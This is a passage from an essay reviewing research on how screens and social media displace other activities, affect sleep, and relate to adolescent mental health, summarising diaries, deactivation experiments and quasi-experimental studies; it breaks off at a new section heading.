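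Ramey accepts that leisure grew but finds a much smaller increase, 1 to 4 hours a week for men and 3 to 5 for women. Part of the disagreement comes from meals and breaks at work. Aguiar and Hurst counted these as work in the early surveys, but the 2003 survey put nearly all of them under eating and drinking, so a change of category looked like a fall in work. Excluding meals and breaks from work in every year reduces the fall in paid work between 1965 and 2003 from 4.5 hours a week to 2.2. Gardening has a similar problem, because the 2003 figures for it include yard work and pool cleaning, which the earlier surveys listed elsewhere.

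Ramey also moves pet care and the physical care of children out of leisure, since households can pay someone else to do them and people rate them as less enjoyable than paid work. Parents may disagree with that judgement, but the corrections for meals and yard work are harder to dispute. The safest reading is that leisure grew by a few hours a week, though comparisons between surveys with different coding rules can easily be wrong by that much. The 2015 and 2025 figures are more reliable because they come from one survey with nearly identical definitions.

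Both sides of this dispute agree that the gains in leisure were very unequal. On Ramey's corrected version of one leisure measure, which includes sleep and meals, men who had not finished high school gained about 7 hours a week between 1965 and 2003, while male college graduates lost about 4. This split predates the first iPhone, released in 2007, so feeds cannot have started it. Among full-time workers in 2025, the lowest-paid quarter still had 29 minutes more leisure a day than the highest-paid quarter. They spent 39 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use, compared with 22 minutes for the highest-paid.

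### What replaces an extra hour online

National averages hide what individuals give up, so some researchers have compared people within the diaries. Wallsten's *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online?* found 0.27 fewer minutes of other leisure for each extra minute of online leisure. Wallsten took this small figure as a sign that some online leisure happens at the same time as offline leisure. That is plausible, but the figure could also mean that online leisure mostly displaces activities other than leisure. In a diary of main activities, a recorded minute online has to replace some other recorded minute, so if only 0.27 of it comes from other leisure, the remaining 0.73 comes from work, chores, education, sleep and so on.

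Wallsten's work also suggests that newer online media were replacing older ones, since online leisure was increasingly associated with less time spent on personal email. Online leisure was growing, and its negative association with offline leisure was getting stronger.

In the national figures, games and computers gained twelve minutes between 2015 and 2025, while other leisure lost fifteen. At a rate of 0.27, that gain would account for only about three of the fifteen minutes lost. Even if the true rate were twice as large by 2025, most of the loss would need some other explanation.

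The estimate is also a correlation, and it could be too low or too high. Someone with a day off has more time for every kind of leisure, which makes online leisure seem to displace less than it does. Someone whose friends have cancelled may go online because the evening is empty, which makes online leisure seem to displace more than it does.

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) examined whether gaming and recreational computing have displaced paid work. Since 2004, American men aged 21 to 30 have cut their working hours by more than older men or women, and have shifted their leisure towards these activities. But they might be playing more because they have less work, rather than working less because they play more. To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how time on each activity rises with a person's total leisure.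 They call an activity a leisure luxury if its share of free time grows as free time grows, and they found that recreational computing was distinctly a leisure luxury for younger men.

In a hypothetical example, 1% more leisure normally brings 2% more gaming, so a 5% rise in young men's leisure should raise their gaming by about 10%. If their gaming rises by 40% instead, the method attributes the other 30 percentage points to better games. Better games make an hour of leisure worth more, and so make work less attractive.

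In the 2017 working paper, Aguiar and colleagues calculated that improvements in games and recreational computing since 2004 explain about half the rise in young men's leisure. They predict that these improvements reduced young men's paid hours by 1.5 to 3.0%, or 36 to 72 minutes of a 40-hour week. That is 38 to 79% of the extra decline in young men's hours relative to older men's. The method attributes any otherwise unexplained increase in play to better technology, so it would overstate technology's effect if young men now play more because their friends do or because more of them live with their parents.

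### What the trend can't settle

Americans had already been using smartphones for years by 2015, so comparing 2015 with 2025 can't show what changed when phones arrived. It can only show what changed as people used them more and as feeds got better at holding their attention.

Much else changed between those two years. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted social life. The share of employed people who did some work at home on days they worked rose from 24% to 35%, having been 19% in 2003. People who work at home may see fewer colleagues and have fewer chances to go for a drink with them after work. Among people aged 25 to 34, time spent caring for household members fell by 16 minutes a day and total leisure rose by 15. This seems to reflect people having fewer children, though if the model of marriage and fertility discussed earlier is right, better entertainment is partly why.

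Losing company can also increase screen time. People whose friends have moved away, or who no longer have an office to go to, may pick up their phones because they have time to fill. Diaries can't distinguish them from people who stopped seeing friends because their phones were more attractive, since both report an evening of scrolling. To tell the two apart, researchers need something that changes screen time without directly changing social life, such as an experiment that pays randomly chosen users to give up an app.

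## Where does the time go when an app is taken away?

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using an app, then compare how they spend their time with how users who keep the app spend theirs. Because the groups are chosen at random, any difference between them is probably an effect of leaving the app.

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments of this kind took place in the United States before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. Meta, which owns both apps, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. People who clicked said what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts, and those willing to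 do it for $25 a week could join.

The researchers randomly chose 27% of participants and offered them $150 to stay off the app for six weeks. They offered the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups had agreed to the same terms and spent some time away, so the comparison isolates the effect of five more weeks off the app.

On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the group paid to stay away from Facebook still used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this by scaling up the difference between the groups. On their measure, the larger payment cut Facebook use by about 87%, so a raw difference of 0.052, for example, becomes 0.052 / 0.87 ≈ 0.060 for someone who stays away completely.

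Participants could also let the researchers track their phones, and 25 to 29% provided usable data. Quitting Facebook cut time on that app by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Quitting Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and had no detectable effect on total app time. No single app took most of the freed time. People who quit Facebook spent four more minutes a day on Instagram and a few more minutes on each of several other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and web browsers.

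Some of the time people stopped spending on Instagram may have gone offline, since a shift of two or three minutes would be hard to detect in a total that varies a great deal from person to person. The nine minutes that Facebook quitters cut from their phone use may not have gone to friends or sleep. The tracking counted only phone apps, so it could not distinguish those activities from watching television.

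An earlier Facebook trial found a larger shift to time offline. *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025) describes both trials. In the earlier one, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group to quit for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. That study, published in 2020, relied on participants' own accounts of how they spent their time. People probably remember an evening out better than a few extra minutes on each of six apps, so their accounts would overstate the time that went offline. The pandemic may also explain part of the difference, because there was less to do away from a screen during the later trial, in autumn 2020.

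### Metered phones outside an election

Another experiment with metered phones found that more of the time moved offline. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) paid American Android users $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use over four weeks in June 2023. They calculated diversion ratios, the share of the time cut from one activity that goes to another. For Facebook, 39% of the time went offline, and for Instagram 29%. The rest went to other apps, but not mainly to similar ones. Only 6% of the time cut from Facebook went to Instagram and Snapchat, and games took more of it than any other kind of app. YouTube took the largest share of the time cut from Instagram.

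Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it, and these results fit Meta's defence that Facebook competes with everything else that fills people's time. But independent work suggests the same. In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) installed software that blocked Instagram or YouTube on students' phones. Participants moved their time to several kinds of app and also substantially to non-digital activities. The study had only 366 students, so the estimates for each activity are noisy.

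The experiments' estimates of how much of the freed time goes offline range from roughly none to two-fifths, but in the metered trials by Allcott's and Goodman's teams, most of it stayed on the phone. The time-budget formula described earlier predicts that less would stay there, because it assumes people spread freed time over their other activities in proportion to how long they already spend on each. Even someone who uses other apps for five hours a day would give those apps only about a fifth of the time freed from Facebook, and most of the rest would go to sleep, work and chores.

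Apps must therefore be much closer substitutes for one another than for other activities. Goodman and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on Becker's theory. A person who cuts back on one app has more spare time, which makes each hour less valuable to them, so they turn to other activities that take a lot of time but little money. Circumstances probably matter too, since someone who used to open Facebook in a queue still has a phone and three minutes to fill, and can't use those minutes to see a friend or catch up on sleep.

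If so, a company that makes its feed harder to put down takes most of its extra minutes from other apps. It could have little effect on sleep or time with other people, even if all the apps together take a lot of time from both.

### Small changes in mood

Participants in the 2020 experiments also reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who quit Facebook and by 0.041 among those who quit Instagram. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and an improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile.

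The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result no longer met the researchers' own threshold once they allowed for the 61 outcomes they tested. *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), a critical article in the magazine *Reason*, quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who thinks people begin to notice an effect only at about 0.41 SD. Both effects are far below that. According to the researchers' comparison with 419 randomised trials, however, they are about a fifth as large as the effect of the average psychological intervention, which is not trivial for simply closing an account.

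People who quit Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before, so their improvement, if real, can't have come from more time offline. Allcott and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to differences between what people experience on Instagram and on the apps that replaced it.

The participants in the Facebook experiment were an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million people, and fewer than 0.2% ended up in the main sample. The study also excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stay off the app, which probably left out many of the people most attached to it. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users on traits such as race, education and party, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

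The election is less of a concern than it seems. If political content had driven the changes in mood, the most politically active participants should have improved much more than the others, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Participants also quit while their friends stayed on the app. Someone who quits alone may miss invitations, and the people they might have met may still be at home scrolling. Allcott and Gentzkow say the results could differ if everyone quit together, and an experiment that randomises individuals can't measure this. They also suspect that restricting more apps would have had larger effects.

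### Giving up five apps at once

Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) tested a wider restriction in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*. They recorded two weeks of normal phone use by 373 Americans aged 18 to 24, most of them female undergraduates, then offered them a week without Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The 295 who accepted cut their use of the five apps from 1.9 hours a day to half an hour, although two-thirds still opened Instagram at some point.

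Participants cut their social media use by an hour and twenty minutes a day, but their phone screens were on for 4.5% longer than before. They also spent 43 more minutes a day at home, while their steps, calls and texts barely changed. The time they took from social media seems to have gone to other things on the phone, and there is no sign that they went out more.

Participants chose whether to take the break and there was no randomised control group, so exams or the weather could have affected the results. The phone sensors also captured only about 59% of the possible data for a typical participant. Still, if people had spent most of the freed time off their phones, total screen time would have fallen by a large amount, and it didn't fall at all.

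Participants reported fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and insomnia on questionnaires after the week, but not less loneliness. Their daily ratings of mood and anxiety did not change significantly. Because they knew what the break was supposed to do, some of the improvement on the questionnaires may reflect their expectations.

### Blocking the internet on the phone

An experiment has to remove apps together to find out what they displace together. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones, over both Wi-Fi and mobile data, for two weeks. Participants could still call, text, and go online on a laptop or tablet. A random half blocked the internet in the first two weeks and the others in the next two, so each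 group served as a comparison for the other.

| Measure | Group | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screen time (minutes a day) | Blocked first | 314 | 161 | 265 |
| | Blocked second | 336 | 322 | 190 |
| Sustained attention score | Blocked first | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| | Blocked second | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

In the first two weeks, daily screen time fell by 153 minutes in the group with the block and by 14 minutes in the group still waiting for it. The difference, about two hours and twenty minutes, is far more than people freed by quitting Facebook, and that time could not have gone to other phone apps.

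Participants said they spent more time seeing people in person, exercising, being in nature, reading books and pursuing hobbies. They reported less news, television and YouTube on any device, which suggests that they didn't just move their viewing to a bigger screen. They also slept more, but the average increase was only 0.14 times the spread of individual changes, compared with 0.70 for offline time. If phones mainly displaced sleep, a block on this scale should have increased sleep more.

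The attention score comes from a five-minute test. Participants watched a series of pictures and had to press a key when they saw a city, which was 90% of the time, but not when they saw a mountain. A higher score means that they told the two apart more reliably. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement to reversing ten years of age-related decline. Practice doesn't explain it, because the waiting group also took the test twice and didn't improve. Participants may have tried harder because they knew when they had the block, though concentration is harder to fake than a positive survey answer.

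None of the changes in time use, social connection, self-control or sleep accounted for the gain in attention. The researchers suggest that people with fewer distractions get more practice at doing one thing at a time. If that is right, losing this practice is another harm of distraction that time diaries don't record.

The evidence that participants spent the time offline is weaker than the evidence that they spent less time on their phones. They only rated whether they had spent more or less time than usual on each activity, and the 2018 Facebook trial also relied on memory. The questions about media also left out social media on a laptop. 83% of participants were keen to cut their phone use from the start, so they may have known better than most people what they would rather be doing.

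Even these volunteers found the block hard to keep. Of the 467 who agreed to it, 266 set it up, and only 119 kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. Two weeks after the block ended, screen time in the group that went first had risen about two-thirds of the way back to its old level.

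## Does media built to hold attention cost sleep?

Time diaries show Americans sleeping more than they did twenty years ago, which suggests that screens did not take their extra hours mainly from sleep. Average sleep rose by 28 minutes a day between 2003 and 2024, with gains for men, women and every age bracket, according to USAFacts' *Are Americans sleeping more or less?* (2026). The average was 9.04 hours in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Latest Numbers*, and the bureau gives 9.03 for 2025.

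Teenagers report sleeping less than they used to. In a national survey of high-school students, the share who sleep less than eight hours rose from 68.9% in 2007 to 76.8% in 2023, as Deseret News (2026) reported. The share who sleep five hours or less rose from 15.8% to 23.0% over the same years, according to Michigan Public's *Teens are sleeping less than ever* (2026), so this group accounts for nearly all of the increase. *Two surveys separated by almost a decade reveal the inexorable decline* reports that French middle-school pupils slept 8 hours 14 minutes on school nights in 2018, down from 8 hours 35 minutes in 2010.

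### Why the two trends differ

The surveys measure different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts naps and spells of sleeplessness as sleep, and its average covers everyone aged 15 or over on all seven days. The students answer "On an average school night, how many hours of sleep do you get?", as reproduced in CDC's *FastStats*. Their answers leave out weekend lie-ins, and high-school students are a small part of the diary sample. An average can also rise while more people sleep badly. USAFacts cites another national survey in which the number of people sleeping under six hours grew between 2004 and 2017.

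Diaries could also record phone use as sleep. Someone who gets into bed at 10:30 and scrolls until 11:15 may tell the interviewer that they went to bed at 10:30. Nobody knows how common this is, but it would make the diaries least reliable for the behaviour in question.

Changes in the population explain little of the 28-minute rise in average sleep, according to a rough check using USAFacts figures. Adults who live with children sleep 32 minutes less than those who don't, and the share of households without children rose by about four percentage points, which adds about one minute to the average. Full-time workers sleep 44 minutes less than people outside the workforce, whose share also grew by about four points, adding less than two minutes. People over 65 sleep only nine minutes more than everyone else. Working from home may matter more, since sleep grew especially fast after 2019.

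Changes in television viewing may also help explain earlier bedtimes. In *The role of shifted television viewing on earlier bedtimes*, Meyer, Saint Onge and Siengsukon (2025) analysed 196,569 American diaries from 2003 to 2019, as streaming spread. Bedtimes moved about 15 minutes earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, the average weekday bedtime moved from 10:55 p.m. to 10:34 p.m., and evening television viewers stopped watching at 9:42 p.m. instead of 10:12 p.m. People over 65, who stream least, did not change their bedtimes. For viewers under 65, the earlier end of evening viewing accounted statistically for nearly half of the shift in bedtimes.

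Meyer and colleagues suggest that streaming lets people watch at times that don't conflict with sleep, whereas a ten o'clock broadcast kept them up. But their data don't identify who was streaming, and people who had decided to go to bed earlier would also have switched off earlier.

The national decline in teenagers' sleep isn't clearly due to screens either. Tanner Bommersbach, a psychiatrist who worked on the analysis of the student survey, told NPR that insufficient sleep had risen more among teenagers with very little screen time than among heavy users. If screens were the main cause of the decline, light users should have largely escaped it. The comparison is of trends, so heavy users may still have slept less than light users in every year. Teenagers who avoid screens are also probably a more unusual group now than in 2007. Still, the result makes it hard to blame screens for most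 of the decline, and Bommersbach suspects early school starts, too many extracurricular activities and less parental monitoring.

### How a phone could cost sleep

The simplest mechanism is a later bedtime. Someone who stays up watching until midnight and has to get up at 6:30 loses the sleep they would have had before midnight. This is displacement in the strict sense, and it depends on a fixed wake-up time.

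Mental arousal could delay sleep after the person has put the phone down. Most of these apps require active engagement, which raises arousal when it should be falling, as the sleep researcher Mary Carskadon explains in CTV News' *Teens need to press pause on late night doomscrolling*. Screens also emit light, which suppresses melatonin, the hormone that makes people feel ready for sleep. Researchers disagree about which matters more. In an interview for *Newsday*'s *Smartphones and teens at night* (Spangler, 2026), Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University emphasises stimulation over light, especially texting back and forth and waiting for replies.

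Notifications can interrupt sleep without adding any noticeable screen time. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a study of nearly 9,400 children aged 11 and 12, in which those who silenced their notifications at bedtime slept less than those who switched the phone off. Parents who insist on switching the phone off may also enforce bedtimes, so the phone may not explain the whole difference. The Winston Center at the University of North Carolina describes a smaller study of 59 high-school students who wore smartwatches for two weeks. They woke nearly three times a night, for three or four minutes each time, and stayed awake longer when they used their phones around those wakings. The wakings add up to only about ten minutes of lost sleep a night, though broken sleep may do harm beyond the minutes lost.

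How an app's design affects sleep depends on whether light or arousal is the main cause of lost sleep. A feed emits much the same light as an e-book on the same phone, so if light is the main cause, design matters only because it keeps the screen on for longer. If arousal is the main cause, what is on the screen matters as well.

### Phones after ten o'clock

The most direct evidence on teenagers comes from a study by Hale and her colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics* (October 2026). According to Aiken's *Screens and Teen Sleep* (2026), an app logged the phone use of 425 American teenagers, all Android users and aged 15 on average, while a Fitbit measured their sleep for a median of 18 nights. The researchers compared each teenager's heavier phone nights with their own typical nights, so lasting differences between people, such as temperament or family income, can't explain the results.

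Each extra 30 minutes of phone use after 10 p.m. was associated with falling asleep 26 minutes later, waking 11 minutes later and sleeping 13 minutes less. Spangler reports that on nights when teenagers used their phones more than their own average, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. Spangler's figures compare nights of heavier and lighter use rather than giving a change per half hour, so they need not match the first set.

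The teenagers used their phones for about 40 minutes after 10 p.m., mostly on social media. If the link with sleep were entirely causal and each minute had the same effect, that use would shorten their sleep by about 17 minutes a night.

The delay in falling asleep was almost as long as the phone use, at 26 minutes for 30 minutes of use. The phone seems to have delayed sleep simply by taking up time, since a strong effect of arousal or light would have added a further delay. Phone use in the last 5 to 15 minutes before sleep was also associated with more time awake in the first half hour of the night, but Aiken describes this effect as small, and it faded when the teenagers had stopped at least 20 minutes before falling asleep.

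A serious weakness of the causal interpretation is that a teenager who can't sleep may pick up the phone. Measuring phone use after 10 p.m. adds to the problem, because teenagers who stay up later have more time to use a phone. Someone kept awake until 1 a.m. by homework, an argument or a late match has three hours, while someone asleep by 10:30 has half an hour. Late nights would therefore bring more late phone use even if phones had no effect on sleep. This would also make the link strongest for use after midnight, as the researchers found, because only teenagers who are still awake can use a phone then. Comparing different nights for the same teenager doesn't help, since the causes of late nights vary from day to day.

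### Screen time and sleep three months later

Following people for longer might show whether screen use comes before poor sleep. Hökby, Alvarsson and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescents' screen time displaces multiple sleep pathways and elevates depressive symptoms*, surveyed 4,810 pupils aged 12 to 16 at 55 schools in Stockholm County. They used screen time at the start to predict sleep three months later, and used both to predict depressive symptoms after twelve months. The pupils reported three to four hours of leisure screen time a day and slept 8.2 hours a night on average.

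Pupils with more screen time at the start of the study were sleeping less, and later, after three months. One standard deviation more screen time, which is roughly one step on the study's six-step scale or about two hours a day, went with an estimated 15 minutes less sleep a night for girls and 12 for boys. The midpoint of their weekend sleep was also about 20 minutes later. Girls' sleep quality was worse too, while boys' did not clearly change. The difference in sleep per hour of screen time is much smaller than the American teenagers' 13 minutes per half hour, which makes sense if most of the pupils' screen time falls in the afternoon and early evening and replaces something other than sleep.

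The link to later depressive symptoms was small, at 0.054 standard deviations for girls and 0.032 for boys. Among girls, sleep quality accounted for 57% of the link, sleep timing for 45% and sleep duration for 38%. Hökby and colleagues calculated these percentages separately and they overlap, so they can't be added together. Among boys, none of the sleep measures explained the link.

Hökby and colleagues say they tested the order of events, not true causation. A pupil who already slept badly in September, and stayed on the computer because of it, would probably still sleep badly in December, so the screen time would precede the December sleep problems without having caused them. A stressful home or a naturally late body clock could also produce both heavy screen use and poor sleep. The researchers did not adjust for such factors, arguing that in a large random sample they should be distributed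 as they are in the population. But random sampling makes the pupils resemble Stockholm's pupils in general, and doesn't make heavy screen users resemble other pupils, as random assignment in an experiment would.

The study has other weaknesses. Only 40% of the pupils had complete data, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Pupils reported their own sleep and screen time. The questions, asked from 2016 to 2019, combined television, games and the internet, so an evening of feeds looks the same in the data as an evening of films.

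### Broadband and the alarm clock

To measure how faster internet affects sleep, economists need differences in access that are unrelated to how people sleep. In *Broadband Internet, Digital Temptations, and Sleep*, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2017) found such differences in Germany's old telephone network. DSL, which carries broadband over telephone lines, became much more expensive when a home was over 4,200 metres from its local exchange, and engineers had placed the exchanges long before anyone wanted broadband. Parts of East Germany had also installed an advanced optical network in the early 1990s that was incompatible with DSL. If these historical differences affect sleep only through internet access, researchers can treat them much like random assignment.

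The data cover 24,680 people aged 18 to 59, interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. DSL cut weekday sleep by an estimated 25 minutes overall and 70 minutes among people aged 18 to 30. It also raised the share of people who slept six hours or less by an estimated 25 percentage points.

The margin of error around the 25-minute estimate runs from almost nothing to about 49 minutes. The method also magnifies small differences. Living beyond the 4,200-metre line lowered the chance of having DSL by about 14 percentage points. With that cutoff alone, a 25-minute effect corresponds to a gap of only about 3.5 minutes in average sleep between homes on either side of the line, which the method divides by 0.14. The Facebook trial described earlier scaled up its results in the same way, but divided by 0.87. If people in outlying homes slept a few minutes longer for any other reason, such as quieter streets,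 that alone could produce the whole German estimate. Billari and colleagues got similar results when they compared people within 96 smaller regions and when they left out people who had moved, which helps, but each region still contains both town centres and outlying villages.

The pattern across the week is more convincing than the size of the effect. Billari and colleagues found no significant effect at weekends, when people can make up for a late night by getting up later. A neighborhood difference such as quieter streets would presumably affect sleep on Saturdays too. According to the abstract of the published version, *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep* (Billari and Stella, 2018), people with work or family time constraints drove the results. This fits the American teenagers, who woke only 11 minutes later after falling asleep 26 minutes later. Late screen use seems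 to reduce sleep mainly when people have to get up at a fixed time, so the same late-night scrolling would reduce sleep more when school starts earlier.

### Putting the phone away before bed

A randomised trial avoids the problem that people may use their phones because they can't sleep. He, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of restricting bedtime mobile phone use on sleep*, told 19 randomly chosen participants not to use their phones for 30 minutes before bedtime and gave another 19 no such instruction. After four weeks, the restricted group fell asleep faster, slept longer and better, and felt less aroused before sleep. The fall in arousal suggests that phones disturb sleep partly by stimulating people, since going to bed earlier would not by itself make them feel calmer.

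A trial with 38 participants can detect only fairly large effects and tends to exaggerate those it finds. The participants also recorded their own sleep and knew what the researchers had asked of them, so their records may well reflect an expectation that giving up their phones for a month would improve their sleep.

The trial described earlier that blocked mobile internet for two weeks was much larger and cut far more screen time, yet it lengthened sleep only slightly. A rule for the last half hour of the day may protect sleep about as well as an all-day ban, because screen time before ten in the evening mostly replaces other activities. This is a guess based on two very different trials, and a direct comparison could test it.

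### Endless feeds or any screen?

None of these studies changed how an app works while letting people keep their phones, which is what it would take to separate the effect of a feed built to hold attention from that of a film or a long group chat. The broadband study measured internet access in years when many Germans went online by computer, and the bedtime trial removed the phone altogether. In the *JAMA Pediatrics* study, teenagers' phone use at night was mostly social media, but the published summaries don't compare its effect on sleep with that of other apps.

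Much late phone use does go to feeds. An earlier study, which also tracked use automatically, found that 657 American adolescents used their phones for 50 minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, and that social media took up over 65% of that time (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). These figures don't show whether the teenagers would have been asleep without social media.

The German paper, which also analysed time diaries from 2012 and 2013, comes closest to comparing kinds of media. Among adults aged 18 to 59, each half hour spent on computer games between 9 p.m. and midnight was associated with 7.6 fewer minutes of sleep, compared with 5.2 for a computer or smartphone and 2.5 for television. That order fits Hale's emphasis on stimulation, since games demand the most from the user and television the least. But among people under 31, an evening of television was associated with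 more sleep. Television doesn't plausibly lengthen sleep, so this probably reflects who stays in on a given night, and the figures for games may too.

Design can also help people sleep, if Meyer and colleagues are right about streaming. With on-demand video, people no longer have to stay up for a programme shown at a fixed time. But many of the same services start the next episode automatically, which removes a natural moment to stop. The American diaries reflect the combined effect of both changes, and they show adults under 65 going to bed earlier.

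A platform could test the effect on sleep by switching off autoplay, or ending the feed after a set number of posts, for randomly chosen users who wear sleep trackers. Changing one app might not reveal much, because people who give up one app mostly turn to others on the same phone. A better test would apply the change to every feed on the phone after ten at night and leave messages, music and ordinary video alone. If sleep then improved about as much as it does when people put the phone away, the feeds would account for most of the sleep lost to phone use.

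## Does screen time harm adolescents' mental health?

Depression and anxiety have become more common among adolescents in the United States and several other countries since about 2010. Most researchers accept this but disagree sharply about how much smartphones and social media contributed. Phone use may contribute by reducing sleep. Researchers also debate the role of what teenagers see and do on their phones, and whether unhappy teenagers use them differently in the first place.

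### The case for harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, mainly blame smartphones and social media for the decline in adolescents' mental health. Their best evidence is that the decline began soon after teenagers got smartphones, appeared at about the same time in the English-speaking and Nordic countries, and was steeper among girls, who spend more time on social media than boys do. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018 (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022, *Social Media and Mental Health*).

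Any rival explanation has to fit the whole pattern. American school shootings can't explain a decline in British teenagers' mental health, and the 2008 financial crisis doesn't easily explain why teenagers kept getting unhappier while employment recovered.

Haidt proposes several mechanisms, including social comparison, hostile messages and less time with friends and family. He and Twenge think small harms add up over adolescence. If so, a study lasting a few weeks would miss most of the damage. Some of the harm may also fall on whole groups. A girl without a phone still loses company if her friends are all looking at theirs, and a comparison of heavy and light users in the same school would not detect that.

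### The case against

The best-known critics are the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who base their case on data about individuals. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, and that eating potatoes was linked to wellbeing almost as strongly. Odgers argues that the research as a whole shows small and mixed associations, and that these arise partly because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently.

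The critics also offer another explanation for the trend. In *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, Hales summarises a study with Keith Hampton which argues that today's teenagers are a "constrained generation". Unsupervised outdoor play has declined since the late 1950s. American school reforms cut recess and the time between classes, and rising inequality has pushed parents towards structured activities that might improve their children's prospects. Teenagers who have fewer chances to meet freely may use social media as a substitute.

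Hampton and Hales followed 653 teenagers for three years from spring 2019. Girls who used social media more in early adolescence went on to gain more self-esteem, but there was no significant relationship among boys. The gain for girls was about as large as the loss associated with pandemic lockdowns. Social media use preceded a fall in girls' time with family but not with friends, and the pattern was similar for boys who played video games.

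This counts against the claim that social media replaces friends, though it suggests that teenagers give up some time with their parents. It is weaker evidence about illness, because self-esteem is not a measure of depression, and sociable girls may join social media earlier. The constrained-generation account also has weaknesses. Its causes built up over decades, so they don't explain well why mental health worsened sharply around 2010, and they don't explain well why girls fared worse.

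### What a small average effect means

A factor that accounts for 0.4% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. If that link were entirely causal, raising a teenager's technology use by one standard deviation (SD) would lower their wellbeing by about 0.06 SD. Twenge and Haidt object that Orben and Przybylski's measure combined television and games with social media. They found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 when they looked only at girls' social media use.

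A rise in distress that hardly any individual would notice can still matter for a whole population. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are above the threshold for a disorder. If everyone's distress rises by 0.085 SD, the effect size Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found for Facebook, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6%. In a country with 10 million teenagers, that means about 160,000 more with a disorder.

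The same average can also hide serious harm to a few teenagers. If nine in ten are unaffected and the tenth gets worse by 0.85 SD, the average effect is still 0.085 SD, and about 12.3% end up above the line. Some parents would then be right that their child had changed dramatically, and most would be right that theirs had not.

The trend is harder to explain. For the share of teenagers above the cutoff to rise by 83%, from 10% to 18.3%, the whole distribution has to shift by about 0.38 SD. An effect of 0.085 SD covers less than a quarter of that, and one of 0.06 SD about a sixth. Haidt and Twenge can be right about the trend only if today's apps do much more harm than researchers have measured, or if much of the harm reaches teenagers through their friends and classmates, which comparisons between individuals don't capture. Even if social media seriously harms some teenagers, the critics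 could still be right about the trend.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

One study measures effects on a whole community. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in stages, and only people with a college email address could join. Braghieri and colleagues combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with seventeen waves of a national survey of students' health.

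The researchers compared how students' mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed over the same period at other colleges. For example, if distress rose by 0.10 SD at the first group and by 0.02 SD at the second, the estimated effect of Facebook would be 0.08 SD. This assumes that distress would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is questionable because more selective colleges got Facebook earlier. The researchers therefore allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, and also compared students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time.

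Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised their index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years they could observe, which fits Haidt and Twenge's idea that harm accumulates. Depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose among the students most susceptible to mental illness. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, the researchers calculate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

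Facebook seems to have harmed students' mental health through social comparison. The effects were larger for students living off campus, for poorer students and for those outside fraternities and sororities, all of whom might feel that others were having a better time. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use explained the harm, so Facebook probably didn't cause it by taking time from study or sleep.

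Unlike today's apps, early Facebook had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The college data are therefore little evidence about recommender systems. They do suggest that showing students their peers' lives can harm them even when no software is choosing posts to hold their attention, but they can't show whether a feed makes this worse.

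### Which comes first

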